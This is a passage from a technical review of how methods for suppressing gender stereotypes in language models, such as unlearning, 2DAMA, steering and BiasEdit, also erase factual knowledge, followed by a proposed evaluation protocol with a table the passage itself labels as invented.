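A question that names Harry Potter once and a character two steps away once scores 1 + 0.72, or 1.72. Before unlearning, models answered questions with higher scores more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method that retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and topic, at −0.14 to −0.25. Models were then less likely to answer the higher-scoring, better-connected questions correctly and more likely to fabricate answers to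 them.

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly changes those parameters. To test whether the link was causal, they reworded questions to name more or fewer people or things while asking for the same fact. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after the generic retraining but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering it had the opposite effects.

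The rewording changed the question, not how the model stored the fact, so it can't establish that explanation. Extra names give the model more clues, which could account for the rise to 69%. They also make a question look more like the forget set, which might lead a model trained by gradient ascent to avoid the answer. In another of their results, which doesn't fit the pattern, phrasing questions as if an authority were asking raised the average connectedness score but also increased correct answers after gradient ascent in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 points.

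The reversal is still a reason not to assume that common, well-connected facts are safe. The fact that a king is male is connected to much else in a model, and those connections might protect it under one intervention and expose it under another. But the study covers only facts the researchers wanted to remove, so it doesn't show which retained facts survive.

### A stereotype has no forget set of its own

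Engineers can use topic labels to collect biology articles for unlearning, but no comparable collection exists for the stereotype that a nurse is a woman. A model learns this association partly from true sentences about real nurses, most of whom are women. Making the model forget those sentences would remove facts about particular nurses and the statistic that most nurses are women, even though the mistake is in how the model uses the association.

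The fourfold difference that Wybitul and colleagues measured therefore doesn't predict how much damage a gender projection will do. Their result does give more reason to expect damage where knowledge shares structure, such as the neurons that GKnow found behind both stereotypes and definitions. The amount of damage also depends on the method, since LEACE can erase a direction that overlaps with a fact's direction and leave the fact intact if the two vary independently. The finding about distance applies more directly. Facts that use the same words and activations as the stereotype are the most likely to be damaged, and only questions about those facts will detect it.

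*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless applies unlearning to bias. The goal is to equalise a word's probability across groups, not to cut its link with a group entirely. The forget set is StereoSet's stereotyped sentences, and the retain set is the anti-stereotyped versions. A further loss term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original. If a bias reverses during training, the two sets swap roles.

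In Llama3-8B, this lowered the overall stereotype score from 67.7 to 51.7, where 50 is ideal, and changed StereoSet's coherence score by only 0.4 points. Training on the retain set was essential for coherence, which in GPT2-large was 93.0 with it and 57.7 without it. But neither set contains facts such as "a king is male", and the researchers' tests of coherence, sentiment, paraphrase and conversation would not reveal the loss of such facts.

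Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, did test factual knowledge, though not about social groups. They used biased answers to BBQ questions as the forget set and measured MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of general trivia. SDU, their own method, first finds the weights that matter most for the biased answers and then changes mainly those. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

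| Method | BBQ accuracy | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.2% | 23.0% | 50.9% |
| Training on fair answers | 83.4% | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| SDU | 90.9% | 54.3% | 64.1% |

After gradient ascent, the model looked much fairer on BBQ but did no better than guessing on MMLU. It kept most of its trivia knowledge, so part of the MMLU drop probably came from trouble choosing between options rather than lost knowledge. SDU avoided nearly all of the damage these tests can detect.

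Weight changes can also harm knowledge about some groups of people more than others. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) examined model editing, which rewrites individual facts in the weights, and found that edited models were especially likely to lose accurate knowledge about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people. An average over all people would understate the loss for these groups.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) came closest to running the missing test in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*. They wrote true statements about social groups, such as that mothers give birth, and counted how often a debiased BERT gave the same answer as the original. After an unlearning method called Fast Model Debiasing, it gave the same answer for 70.8% of the gender facts and 79.2% of the race facts, while the gender stereotype score improved only from 60.3 to 57.8. Unlearning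 did little better than repeated projection (INLP), which kept 66.7% of the gender facts. The researchers' own method, FAST, trains a small added module. It kept 95.8%, which suggests that much of the loss under unlearning was avoidable.

The scores are mostly multiples of 1/48, so the test probably contains no more than a few dozen gender facts, and the difference between 66.7% and 70.8% could be just one or two facts. A changed answer also isn't always wrong, since the original model may have been mistaken. In an earlier paper, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) applied FAST to Llama-2, which kept its original answer for only 78.6% of such facts. They didn't run an unlearning method on that model, so the comparison between unlearning and gentler methods uses only BERT results.

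## Methods that try to keep the facts

Using less of any suppression method spares more facts, but also more stereotypes. To reduce avoidable loss, a method has to keep more facts while removing the same amount of stereotyping. Of the five methods in this section, only 2DAMA comes with direct measurements of both the facts kept and the stereotyping removed.

Attempts to protect facts go back to word embeddings. Veloso and Schütze list several, including a 2018 method that exempted words gendered by definition and a 2019 method that projected the embeddings into a new, debiased space. In BERT, Limisiewicz and Mareček's filter kept the axes that mattered more for factual gender, and 2DAMA applies a similar idea to the weights of larger models.

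### How 2DAMA sorts the dimensions

2DAMA extends DAMA, a 2024 method that edits feed-forward layers so that a stereotyped subject has less influence on the choice of pronoun. DAMA uses only stereotype prompts. Limisiewicz and colleagues added factual ones, so that the calculation can tell the two signals apart:

1. Fill 11 templates such as "The X laughed because" with 219 professions that have no gender by definition. This gives 2,409 stereotype prompts. Fill the same templates with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to get 286 factual prompts.
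2. Run the model on each prompt and record the vector that enters the layer. Then find the output vector that would make a gendered pronoun most likely.
3. Whiten the layer's output, and place its covariance with the factual signal next to its covariance with the stereotype signal in one matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into dimensions at right angles to one another and gives each signal's share of the variance in each dimension.
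4. Delete the dimensions that mainly carry the stereotype, using the LEACE formula with only those dimensions in Q, and multiply the result into the layer's weights.

Step 4 depends on a threshold, t, and the paper gives the rule in two conflicting forms. According to the main text, the engineer deletes dimensions that correlate t times more strongly with the facts than with the stereotypes, which would remove the very thing the method should protect. According to a figure caption, the engineer keeps a dimension if its stereotype covariance is below the threshold. The results fit the caption. With t at 0.05 in Llama 2 13B, the edit deletes between 304 and 782 dimensions per layer and keeps between 12 and 22. Those few retain 31% to 46% of the covariance with factual gender but only about 1% of the covariance with stereotypes. The working rule is therefore almost certainly:

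keep a dimension if stereotype variance < t × factual variance

At 0.05, this protects only dimensions in which the facts outweigh the stereotypes by more than 20 to 1. Such dimensions exist because factual gender is concentrated in a few high-covariance dimensions, while the stereotypes are spread across many low-covariance ones.

### A guarantee that doesn't hold in practice

Limisiewicz and colleagues also give a theorem showing that, under two assumptions, erasing the stereotype with LEACE leaves the activation's covariance with the factual label unchanged. The first assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once you know the activation, the stereotype label adds no information about the factual label. The second is that the activation covaries with the two labels through subspaces at right angles.

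The researchers call the first assumption strong and unlikely to hold, and they give up the guarantee in their practical method. The second assumption has a less obvious problem, which is that the proof treats the whitening matrix as a rotation. A rotation preserves right angles, but whitening also stretches the space. The angle after whitening is the one that matters, which is why LEACE could keep the whole fact in the earlier two-signal example. Directions that start at right angles can also no longer be at right angles after whitening, and erasing one then changes the covariance with the other.

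LEACE requires the linearly readable parts of the two labels to be uncorrelated, so the correlation limit on linear erasure still applies. Real activations don't appear to meet this condition. In Llama 2 13B, the edit erased about 99% of the stereotype covariance in each layer, but it also erased 54% to 69% of the factual covariance, even though the method was protecting the most factual dimensions.

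### What 2DAMA keeps and loses

To test the edited models, Limisiewicz and colleagues used professions that were not among the 219. Each one had a stereotype score and a factual score between −1 (female) and 1 (male). They then fitted a line to the model's preference for "he":

P(he) − P(she) = a_s × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + constant

A factual coefficient a_f of 0.333 means a word that is male by definition raises "he" over "she" by 33 percentage points compared with a neutral word. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to. The last column of the table gives the gap in WinoBias accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it.

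| Model | Edit | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 |
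| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

2DAMA is designed to keep factual signal, but in Llama 3 8B it removed 37% of the factual coefficient, along with 47% of the stereotype coefficient. It kept more than twice as much of the factual signal as DAMA, but also twice as much of the stereotype signal.

Some of 2DAMA's advantage comes from editing the model less strongly. Suppose an engineer applied DAMA with LEACE to Llama 3 at about 70% strength, and the coefficients changed in proportion. The stereotype coefficient would be 0.140, the same as 2DAMA's, and the factual coefficient would be 0.212, slightly better than 2DAMA's. By this rough estimate, 2DAMA's added complexity did not help in Llama 3. It did help in Llama 2 13B, where a weaker LEACE edit that matched 2DAMA on stereotypes would have a factual coefficient of about 0.18, compared with 2DAMA's 0.206. In Llama 2 7B, the difference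 is negligible.

2DAMA looks better on WinoBias. In all three models, it reduced the gap about as much as DAMA with LEACE did and kept more of the factual coefficient. If WinoBias is the right measure of stereotyping, 2DAMA reduces avoidable loss in every model tested.

Erasing 99% of the stereotype covariance in the edited layers only halves the stereotype coefficient, probably because the edit changes only the output of those feed-forward layers. The attention heads and the unedited layers can still pass on a gender bias. The edit also did some general damage to Llama 3, whose scores on the two parts of a science test fell from 67.1% to 63.5% and from 39.9% to 37.9%. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that they edited too many layers.

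Losing facts about gender can harm translation, because English "doctor" has no gender but Czech and German mark one. The researchers edited ALMA-R, a translation model built from Llama 2 13B, and measured how much better it inflected professions for men than for women. In Czech, DAMA with LEACE, an edit meant to reduce bias, widened this gap from 2.1 to 17.7 points. 2DAMA brought the gap down to 14.6 with t at 0.05 and to 7.2 with t at 1, which protects more dimensions. But the higher threshold also left more stereotyping, and in German it overshot, with a gap of 10.1 points in favour of women.

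All of these experiments concern factual gender in words and sentences, not particular facts or group statistics.

### Charging more for well-used directions

2DAMA requires examples of the facts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that needs only ordinary text. It chooses the new activation x by solving:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to dᵀx = α and ‖x‖ = 1

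Here h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and α is the desired alignment with d. Setting α to zero would remove the direction. Many activations satisfy the two constraints, and the formula gives the one that disturbs other features least.

Σ comes from measuring how much a move from h to x changes the model's other features. For a feature with direction f, the reading along f changes by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over every feature worth protecting gives the formula, with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST instead uses the average of hhᵀ over activations from general text. The formula then penalizes a move more heavily if it lies along directions that appear often or strongly in typical activations.

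The solution has no simple closed form. COAST first rotates h towards d (or away from it) until the alignment is α, a standard operation called Slerp. It then moves the activation along the sphere in small steps that reduce the objective while keeping the alignment fixed. If Σ weights every direction equally, Slerp already gives the best solution and the extra steps change nothing.

Σ measures how much a direction is used rather than how much it matters, which is a weakness when the goal is to keep facts. Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 on one token in ten, and another has a strength of 5 on one token in 100,000. Their average squares are 0.1 and 0.00025, so if the two are at right angles, the penalty for disturbing the rare one is 400 times smaller. Many facts about particular people are probably rare in this way. COAST might increase the damage to them, because avoiding directions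 with high penalties pushes the change into directions with low ones.

An engineer could correct this by computing Σ from prompts about gender facts, since Nguyen and colleagues allow for a Σ that weights features by importance or comes from specialised text. Their experiments include no such facts. They steered four chat models towards a behaviour unrelated to social bias and measured accuracy on six general benchmarks of 100 questions each.

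At the same steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition. But nearly all of that gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant, which Slerp does too. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's accuracy was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher than Slerp's, a difference of less than one question per benchmark. The researchers also report a correlation below −0.9 between their cost measure and accuracy in one model. This is weaker support for Σ than it looks, because each data point is a different steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would also correlate with accuracy.

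### Intervening only when something looks biased

Another approach is to steer only when a model seems about to give a stereotyped answer. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear classifier to detect this from the last token's activation at a middle layer. If the classifier's probability of an unbiased answer falls below 50%, FairSteer adds a steering vector at that layer.

The vector is the average difference between pairs of BBQ prompts, one ending in the stereotyped answer and the other in "not enough information". Vectors computed separately for age, religion, gender and the other BBQ categories had cosine similarities above 0.9, so they seem mostly to represent a preference for saying that the text doesn't give the answer, and the vector is probably not specific to gender. If so, applying it would leave gender facts intact in the activations but could lead the model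 to withhold them.

These are the accuracy figures for Llama3-8B. UNQOVER contains only questions that the text doesn't answer. CAL is a competing method that changes only the prompt. The last two columns are for prompts that include a few worked examples.

| Method | BBQ | UNQOVER | BBQ with examples | UNQOVER with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 20.8% | 84.7% | 76.2% |
| Vector always added | 62.2% | – | 74.1% | – |
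| FairSteer | 90.2% | 58.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CAL | 55.5% | 99.8% | 82.7% | 95.7% |

The same vector lowered BBQ accuracy by 9 points when it was always on and raised it by 19 points when the detector controlled it. But Li and colleagues built the detector's data from 58,492 BBQ examples, the size of the whole benchmark, and trained it on four fifths of the combined data, so its training data included most of the test questions. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, the stereotype score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. Detectors trained on a single BBQ category also did much worse on the others, mostly scoring between 65% and 80%, so an engineer can't rely on one to detect a kind of bias that wasn't in its training data.

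The MMLU score barely changed, from 68.37% to 68.34%, but this is partly a result of how the detector was trained. It was trained on 10,266 MMLU examples, all labelled "unbiased", so it learned to stay off for questions that look like MMLU. The researchers left out questions whose answer was option D, and 10,266 is close to three quarters of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the training examples were probably also test questions.

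FairSteer has no test of facts about social groups, where a detector is most likely to go wrong. If someone asks whether most nurses are women, the true answer is also the stereotyped one. A detector that has learned to react to stereotyped answers may fire, and the vector would then push the model towards saying it can't tell.

MAT-Steer replaces the on-off detector with a dial. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, steer for truthfulness, toxicity and bias at the same time, with a separate vector θ_t for each:

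a′ = a + Σ G_t(a) θ_t, with G_t(a) = σ(w_t·a + b_t)

Here Σ is an ordinary sum over the three attributes. Each gate G_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token, so "harmed" in a question about immigration might be steered strongly and "the" hardly at all. Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones. It also penalises gates that open on good answers, gates that open too often on bad ones, and steering vectors that are not at right angles to one another.

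In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. Keeping the vectors at right angles contributed little, and deciding when to intervene mattered more. On TruthfulQA, alignment alone gave 53.8%. Adding the right-angle penalty raised this to 54.4%, while the penalty for opening gates too often raised it to 56.7%.

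Keeping three steering vectors at right angles to each other can't protect a fact that has no vector of its own. To protect gender facts this way, an engineer would have to add a vector for them and keep the bias vector at right angles to it.

The TruthfulQA gain is weak evidence that factual knowledge survived, because MAT-Steer trained on 40% of the benchmark's questions and had a vector specifically for it. MAT-Steer also beat all the competing methods on FaithEval, which was not part of the training. But FaithEval measures attention to the text rather than knowledge, since it rewards answers that follow a given passage even when the passage is false. In one example, the answer scored as correct is that a branch floats because wood is magnetic.

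### Retention losses protect what they contain

Weight editing can protect knowledge by adding it to the training objective. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, train small networks to produce weight changes using groups of three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and the same sentence with "fish". The loss is:

KL(stereotyped ‖ opposite) + KL(opposite ‖ stereotyped) + λ × KL(meaningless before ‖ meaningless after)

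KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first two terms make the stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely. The last term, the retention loss, keeps the probability of the "fish" sentence where it was.

GPT2-medium's coherence score on StereoSet fell by 52 points when the model was edited without the retention loss, and by 9 points with it. But the retention loss only preserves the probabilities of nonsensical sentences. The objective doesn't fix the probabilities of sensible sentences, even true ones, so the edit could make "the king said that she" more likely without any penalty.

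In Llama3-8B, BiasEdit lowered the gender stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2, which is close to ideal. The coherence score fell from 95.8 to 82.4, and accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues describe the impact on language modelling as little to none, which is hard to reconcile with the 13-point drop in coherence. Two older projection methods lowered coherence by less than 2 points, partly because they removed little of the bias, leaving the stereotype score above 68.

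BiasEdit's tests cover reading, science and common sense, but not facts about gender or any other group. The retention loss could easily include such facts. FAST, the small added module, kept 95.8% of gender facts in BERT, so weight-based training can preserve them, at least in a small model.

### Does a prompt do as well?

Prompting is the obvious alternative because it edits neither activations nor weights. In the FairSteer table, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the unmodified model from 71.0% to 84.7% on BBQ. That is a gain of about 14 points, compared with 19 for FairSteer, which needs a detector and a vector. Using FairSteer together with the worked examples added another 7 points.

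Without examples, CAL's prompt apparently led the model to avoid answering, even when the text contained the answer. CAL scored 99.8% on UNQOVER but only 55.5% on BBQ. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on UNQOVER and 50% on BBQ, because the text contains the answer to half of BBQ's questions.

In the MAT-Steer experiments, adding examples to the prompt raised scores by 3 to 5 points per test, while steering raised them by 9 to 12. Using both gave the best results and raised the BBQ score to 63.5%. Self-Debias, the prompt-based method in Xu and colleagues' comparison, did far worse. In Llama3-8B, it lowered the gender stereotype score only to 65.5 and cut coherence by 40 points.

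A user would want the model to rely on definitions, stated facts and statistics but not to guess about individuals, and none of these prompts asked for that. Such a prompt would be easy to write, and any method for keeping facts should have to beat that baseline. 2DAMA and COAST were not compared with any prompt. A prompt to keep the facts might not work well, since the general debiasing prompts that Wang and colleagues tested made models deny true differences between groups, but those prompts didn't ask the model to keep the facts.

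### Real savings and lower doses

The best evidence that a method actually reduces the loss of facts is still the advantage of SPLICE and LEACE over an ordinary projection. 2DAMA's gain over a LEACE edit is smaller and less consistent. It is clear in Llama 2 13B and on WinoBias but absent from the pronoun test in Llama 3. 2DAMA's threshold mainly lets the engineer choose how much stereotyping to accept in order to keep more facts.

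Steering only when a detector triggers it also helps on BBQ, where the same vector did harm when it was always on. This could also protect knowledge about groups if the detector can tell a true statistic from a stereotype, but FairSteer's experiments don't test that. MAT-Steer's gates could help in the same way, but this is also untested. Steering only during training also helps keep facts, at least the new ones in the hallucination experiment.

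COAST and BiasEdit have not been shown to improve the trade-off between suppressing a concept and keeping facts. Most of COAST's benefit comes from preserving length, and its Σ gives rare facts almost no protection. BiasEdit removes more stereotyping than the older projections but also does more damage. Both methods could do better if the facts to be kept were included in COAST's Σ or BiasEdit's retention loss.

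## How to measure the damage

Researchers who measure more than one effect of an intervention often combine the results into a single score, which can rise even as the model loses knowledge.

StereoSet's combined score, which Chand and colleagues used, is a common example. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, named it ICAT, for idealised context association test, and defined it as:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

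LMS is the coherence score and SS is the stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal.

Suppose an engineer suppresses a gender direction, and LMS falls from 95 to 90 while SS falls from 65 to 52. ICAT then rises from 66.5 to 86.4. It would rise by the same amount if the model had also lost the fact that kings are male, because the formula doesn't measure that knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' results for BERT show the same problem in a real model. The table gives ICAT scores calculated from their figures, along with the results of their gender-fact test. AutoDebias and MABEL both retrain the model.

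| Method | SS | LMS | ICAT | Gender facts with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 100% |
| INLP | 56.7 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 66.7% |
| AutoDebias | 59.7 | 86.3 | 69.6 | 58.3% |
| MABEL | 56.3 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 66.7% |
| FAST | 51.2 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 95.8% |

AutoDebias raised BERT's coherence score on StereoSet but changed the model's answers to 42% of the gender facts. The set of facts was small, but that share is too large to dismiss. The change barely showed in GLUE, a group of nine general language tests. The GLUE average fell from 79.2 to 77.4, and nearly all of that drop came from one test.

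FAST had the best ICAT score and also kept the most facts, so the two measures can agree. But ICAT alone couldn't show that FAST had kept the facts, because MABEL also raised the score while changing a third of the answers. Veloso and Schütze's neuron experiments also showed that bias benchmarks can miss a loss of factual gender knowledge.

A model's ICAT score can even rise because the model has lost a statistic about a group. Nadeem and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States to write the items, and kept an item if at least three of five other workers agreed on its labels. These workers judged whether a continuation was a stereotype, not whether it was statistically likely. If an item links nurses with women, a model that assigns a higher probability to a woman counts as stereotyped on that item, even if most nurses are women.

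Researchers have used the ICAT score to rank whole models. *Galactica* (2022) reports that a science model of the same name scored 64.3 on profession items, compared with 57.5 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, although the OpenAI model was more coherent. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) still uses a version of ICAT, subtracted from 1 so that lower is better.

### Three kinds of specificity

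An intervention is specific if it changes only what the engineer meant to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity concerns unrelated abilities, control specificity concerns properties closely related to the target, and robust specificity concerns those related properties under changed conditions. They measure each as a simple difference:

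Δ = score after steering − score before steering

A negative Δ is a loss. The distinction carries over to gender as follows:

| Kind | What should stay the same | Tests after suppressing a gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | Unrelated abilities | Chemistry questions, arithmetic, fluency |
| Control | Closely related knowledge | Kings are male, Florence Nightingale was a woman, most nurses are women |
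| Robust | The same related knowledge under changed conditions | The same facts in new wordings, longer texts, other languages or after a debiasing prompt |

A robust test of whether the model still treats the king as male could surround "king" with female words: "The king had travelled all day with the queen and her two sisters. At the inn, the king laughed because". A model might still choose "he" in a short version of this prompt but switch to "she" here, because suppression has weakened the signal from "king" and the female words nearby outweigh it.

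Testing whether stereotyping stays low in new wordings is also useful to see whether the intended effect carries over, but it doesn't measure robust specificity, which is whether the model keeps the knowledge it should.

Goyal and Daumé applied their scheme to steering that stops models from refusing harmless requests, with refusal of harmful requests as the closely related property. With one method in Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU accuracy didn't change, while the score for safe responses to harmful requests fell by 10 points. MMLU, a general test, didn't detect this damage, much as it didn't detect the loss of neighbouring facts after unlearning.

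Such gaps in testing are common. Of the 12 earlier works on steering that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested general abilities or fluency, two tested a closely related property, and none tested such a property under changed conditions.

### Measuring every side effect at once

Goyal and Daumé's scheme requires someone to decide in advance which properties are closely related to the target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead steered many behaviours one at a time and measured the effect on all the others. Their list of 67 behaviours includes giving examples, showing empathy, refusing borderline requests and admitting uncertainty. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

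The direction for each behaviour was a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. A direction was kept only if steering along it changed the intended behaviour, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Each model answered 96 prompts at five doses, four times per dose. The prompts, which included coding problems, angry customer complaints and requests for stories, were chosen to give the behaviours an occasion to appear. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

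To measure how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, they fitted a straight line to the ratings for each prompt:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) × s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the dose, ᾱ is the average dose, and s is the rating of behaviour j. Suppose the doses are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the ratings are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is 1.7/10, or 0.17 points per unit of dose. Over the whole range of doses, the fitted rating rises by 4 × 0.17, or 0.68 points. The average slope over all prompts is one entry in a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

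Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose, though this control covered only a few cases. The side effects therefore seem to depend on what the directions represent.

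A single pattern, ranging from brief answers to ones with more examples, explanations and suggestions, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. This matters for testing facts, because a model that writes less may mention fewer facts without having lost any. About half of the significant effects changed little when the researchers removed this pattern.

The effects of steering were also often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this asymmetry, because similarity is the same in both orders. On behaviours left out of the fitting, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.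 So an engineer can't establish that suppressing a gender direction will preserve a model's knowledge of certain facts merely by showing that it has little similarity to a direction for those facts.

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. Their formula is:

predicted effect of i on j = (W v_i)·r_j

The vector v_i is the steering direction. W is a matrix, learned from unsteered answers, that predicts an activation four or five layers later from the current one. The vector r_j is a linear probe for behaviour j at that later layer. The forecast estimates how steering along v_i will change the later activation and how much that change will shift the probe's output for behaviour j.

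The researchers flagged the tenth of effects that the formula predicted to be largest. The formula gave the right sign (increase or decrease) for 68% to 78% of them, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity gave the right sign for 66% to 75% of the effects flagged with it, and the difference from the formula was not statistically significant in any model. The formula was better at ranking all the side effects of a direction, and it also works for behaviours that have no usable steering direction. But it was worse at identifying the largest effects than knowing which behaviours tend to react strongly to any steering.

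The 67 behaviours don't include social stereotyping or factual accuracy. For instance, the judge rated whether an answer admitted uncertainty, but not whether it was true. The judge's ratings also need more checking against human ratings. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the preset standard for only four behaviours.

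The study is therefore more useful here for its design than for its evidence about gender. An engineer could build a similar matrix with a row for each concept direction and a column for each kind of knowledge. They could score most columns against known right answers, without a judge.

### A protocol for a gender direction

The columns for a test of gender suppression could come from five separate sets of questions:

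| Test set | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped inferences | A nurse and a surgeon were talking. Which of them was the woman? | Share of answers that follow the stereotype |
| Definitional facts | "The king laughed because" | Probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" |
| Particular facts | Was Walt Whitman, who nursed soldiers, a man? | Accuracy, split by whether the person fits the stereotype |
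| Group statistics | What share of nurses in this country were women in 2020? | Distance from the recorded figure |
| Unrelated knowledge | At what temperature does ethanol boil? | Accuracy |

For definitional facts, "she" and "they" need separate scores, as in Veloso and Schütze's experiments, and every set needs several wordings.

Comparing accuracy before and after suppression can miss damage, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. If ten answers become wrong and ten others become right, accuracy stays the same. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) therefore measures changes to an edited model's original predictions separately from any decline in its general performance. It also recommends keeping the model's original probabilities, so that people who rely on them don't have to recalibrate the model.

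The question sets need to be fairly large. Suppose suppression turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 points. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the loss could easily go unnoticed. The margin falls to about 3 points with 200 questions and 1.5 with 1,000.

The engineer should test at least five doses, including zero, and exclude any at which the model's writing breaks down. Ong and colleagues excluded doses that raised perplexity by more than 20% or made the text too repetitive. Reporting the results at every dose is also better than reporting only a slope. In Ong and colleagues' data, a straight line fitted badly for 12% to 23% of groups of ratings, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A straight line may fit factual accuracy even less well, because a multiple-choice answer can stay the same over several doses and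 then flip.

Two methods are comparable only when they remove the same amount of stereotyping, as the 2DAMA case showed. The engineer can find the dose at which each method reaches the same stereotyping score, then compare how many facts the model keeps at those doses. The engineer should choose the doses on one set of questions and score the results on another, because when a dose is chosen for its good score on one set, part of that score is luck.

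Random directions make a useful control, but projecting one out is too gentle a comparison. For an activation h with n dimensions and a random direction r of length one, the average of (h·r)² is ‖h‖²/n. With 4,096 dimensions, the projection removes only 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length on average. A gender direction may remove far more. A fairer control moves each activation along r by the same distance as the gender projection would:

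h′ = h − (h·d)r

Suppressing a direction for an unrelated concept, such as verb tense, by the same amount would show whether disturbing any meaningful direction does similar damage to the model's knowledge of facts. If it does, the size of the change may be the problem.

The engineer can test calibration by computing the Brier score for each set of facts. To test abstention, the engineer needs ambiguous and disambiguated versions, like those in BBQ, of the questions about individuals.

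The engineer should also report results for the worst-affected group, because *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* found uneven losses across groups after model editing. But picking the worst of several small groups exaggerates the damage. Suppose ten groups each truly lose 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3.5 points. The worst of the ten will appear to lose about 10 points on average. The engineer should therefore choose the groups in advance and retest the worst one on new questions.

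The last step is to put the erased concept back and check whether the lost answers return, a test from amnesic probing that Goyal and Daumé point to. This is more informative than switching off a run-time intervention, which always brings the answers back, whatever caused the loss. After a projection, restoring each activation's own value of h·d would also just undo the intervention, so the engineer can instead add back the average value for male words whenever the subject is male. If the model then gets the king right, it had lost the general signal for "male". If it still gets the king wrong, the projection had probably also removed something more specific to the king. A forced choice, without a "can't tell" option, would separately test whether the model is withholding answers.

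### A worked example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. An engineer compares two methods, A and B, for suppressing a gender direction, using 1,000 questions in each set. The first column shows the share of answers that follow the stereotype, so lower is better. The other columns show the share of correct answers. An estimate of a group statistic counts as correct if it is within 10 points of the recorded figure.

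| Intervention (invented data) | Stereotyped inferences | Definitional facts | Particular facts | Group statistics | Unrelated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Random direction, same size | 59% | 98% | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| A, low dose | 50% | 97% | 79% | 71% | 65% |
| A, medium dose | 40% | 95% | 78% | 66% | 65% |
| A, high dose | 20% | 88% | 74% | 52% | 64% |
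| B, low dose | 50% | 98% | 79% | 73% | 65% |
| B, medium dose | 40% | 97% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
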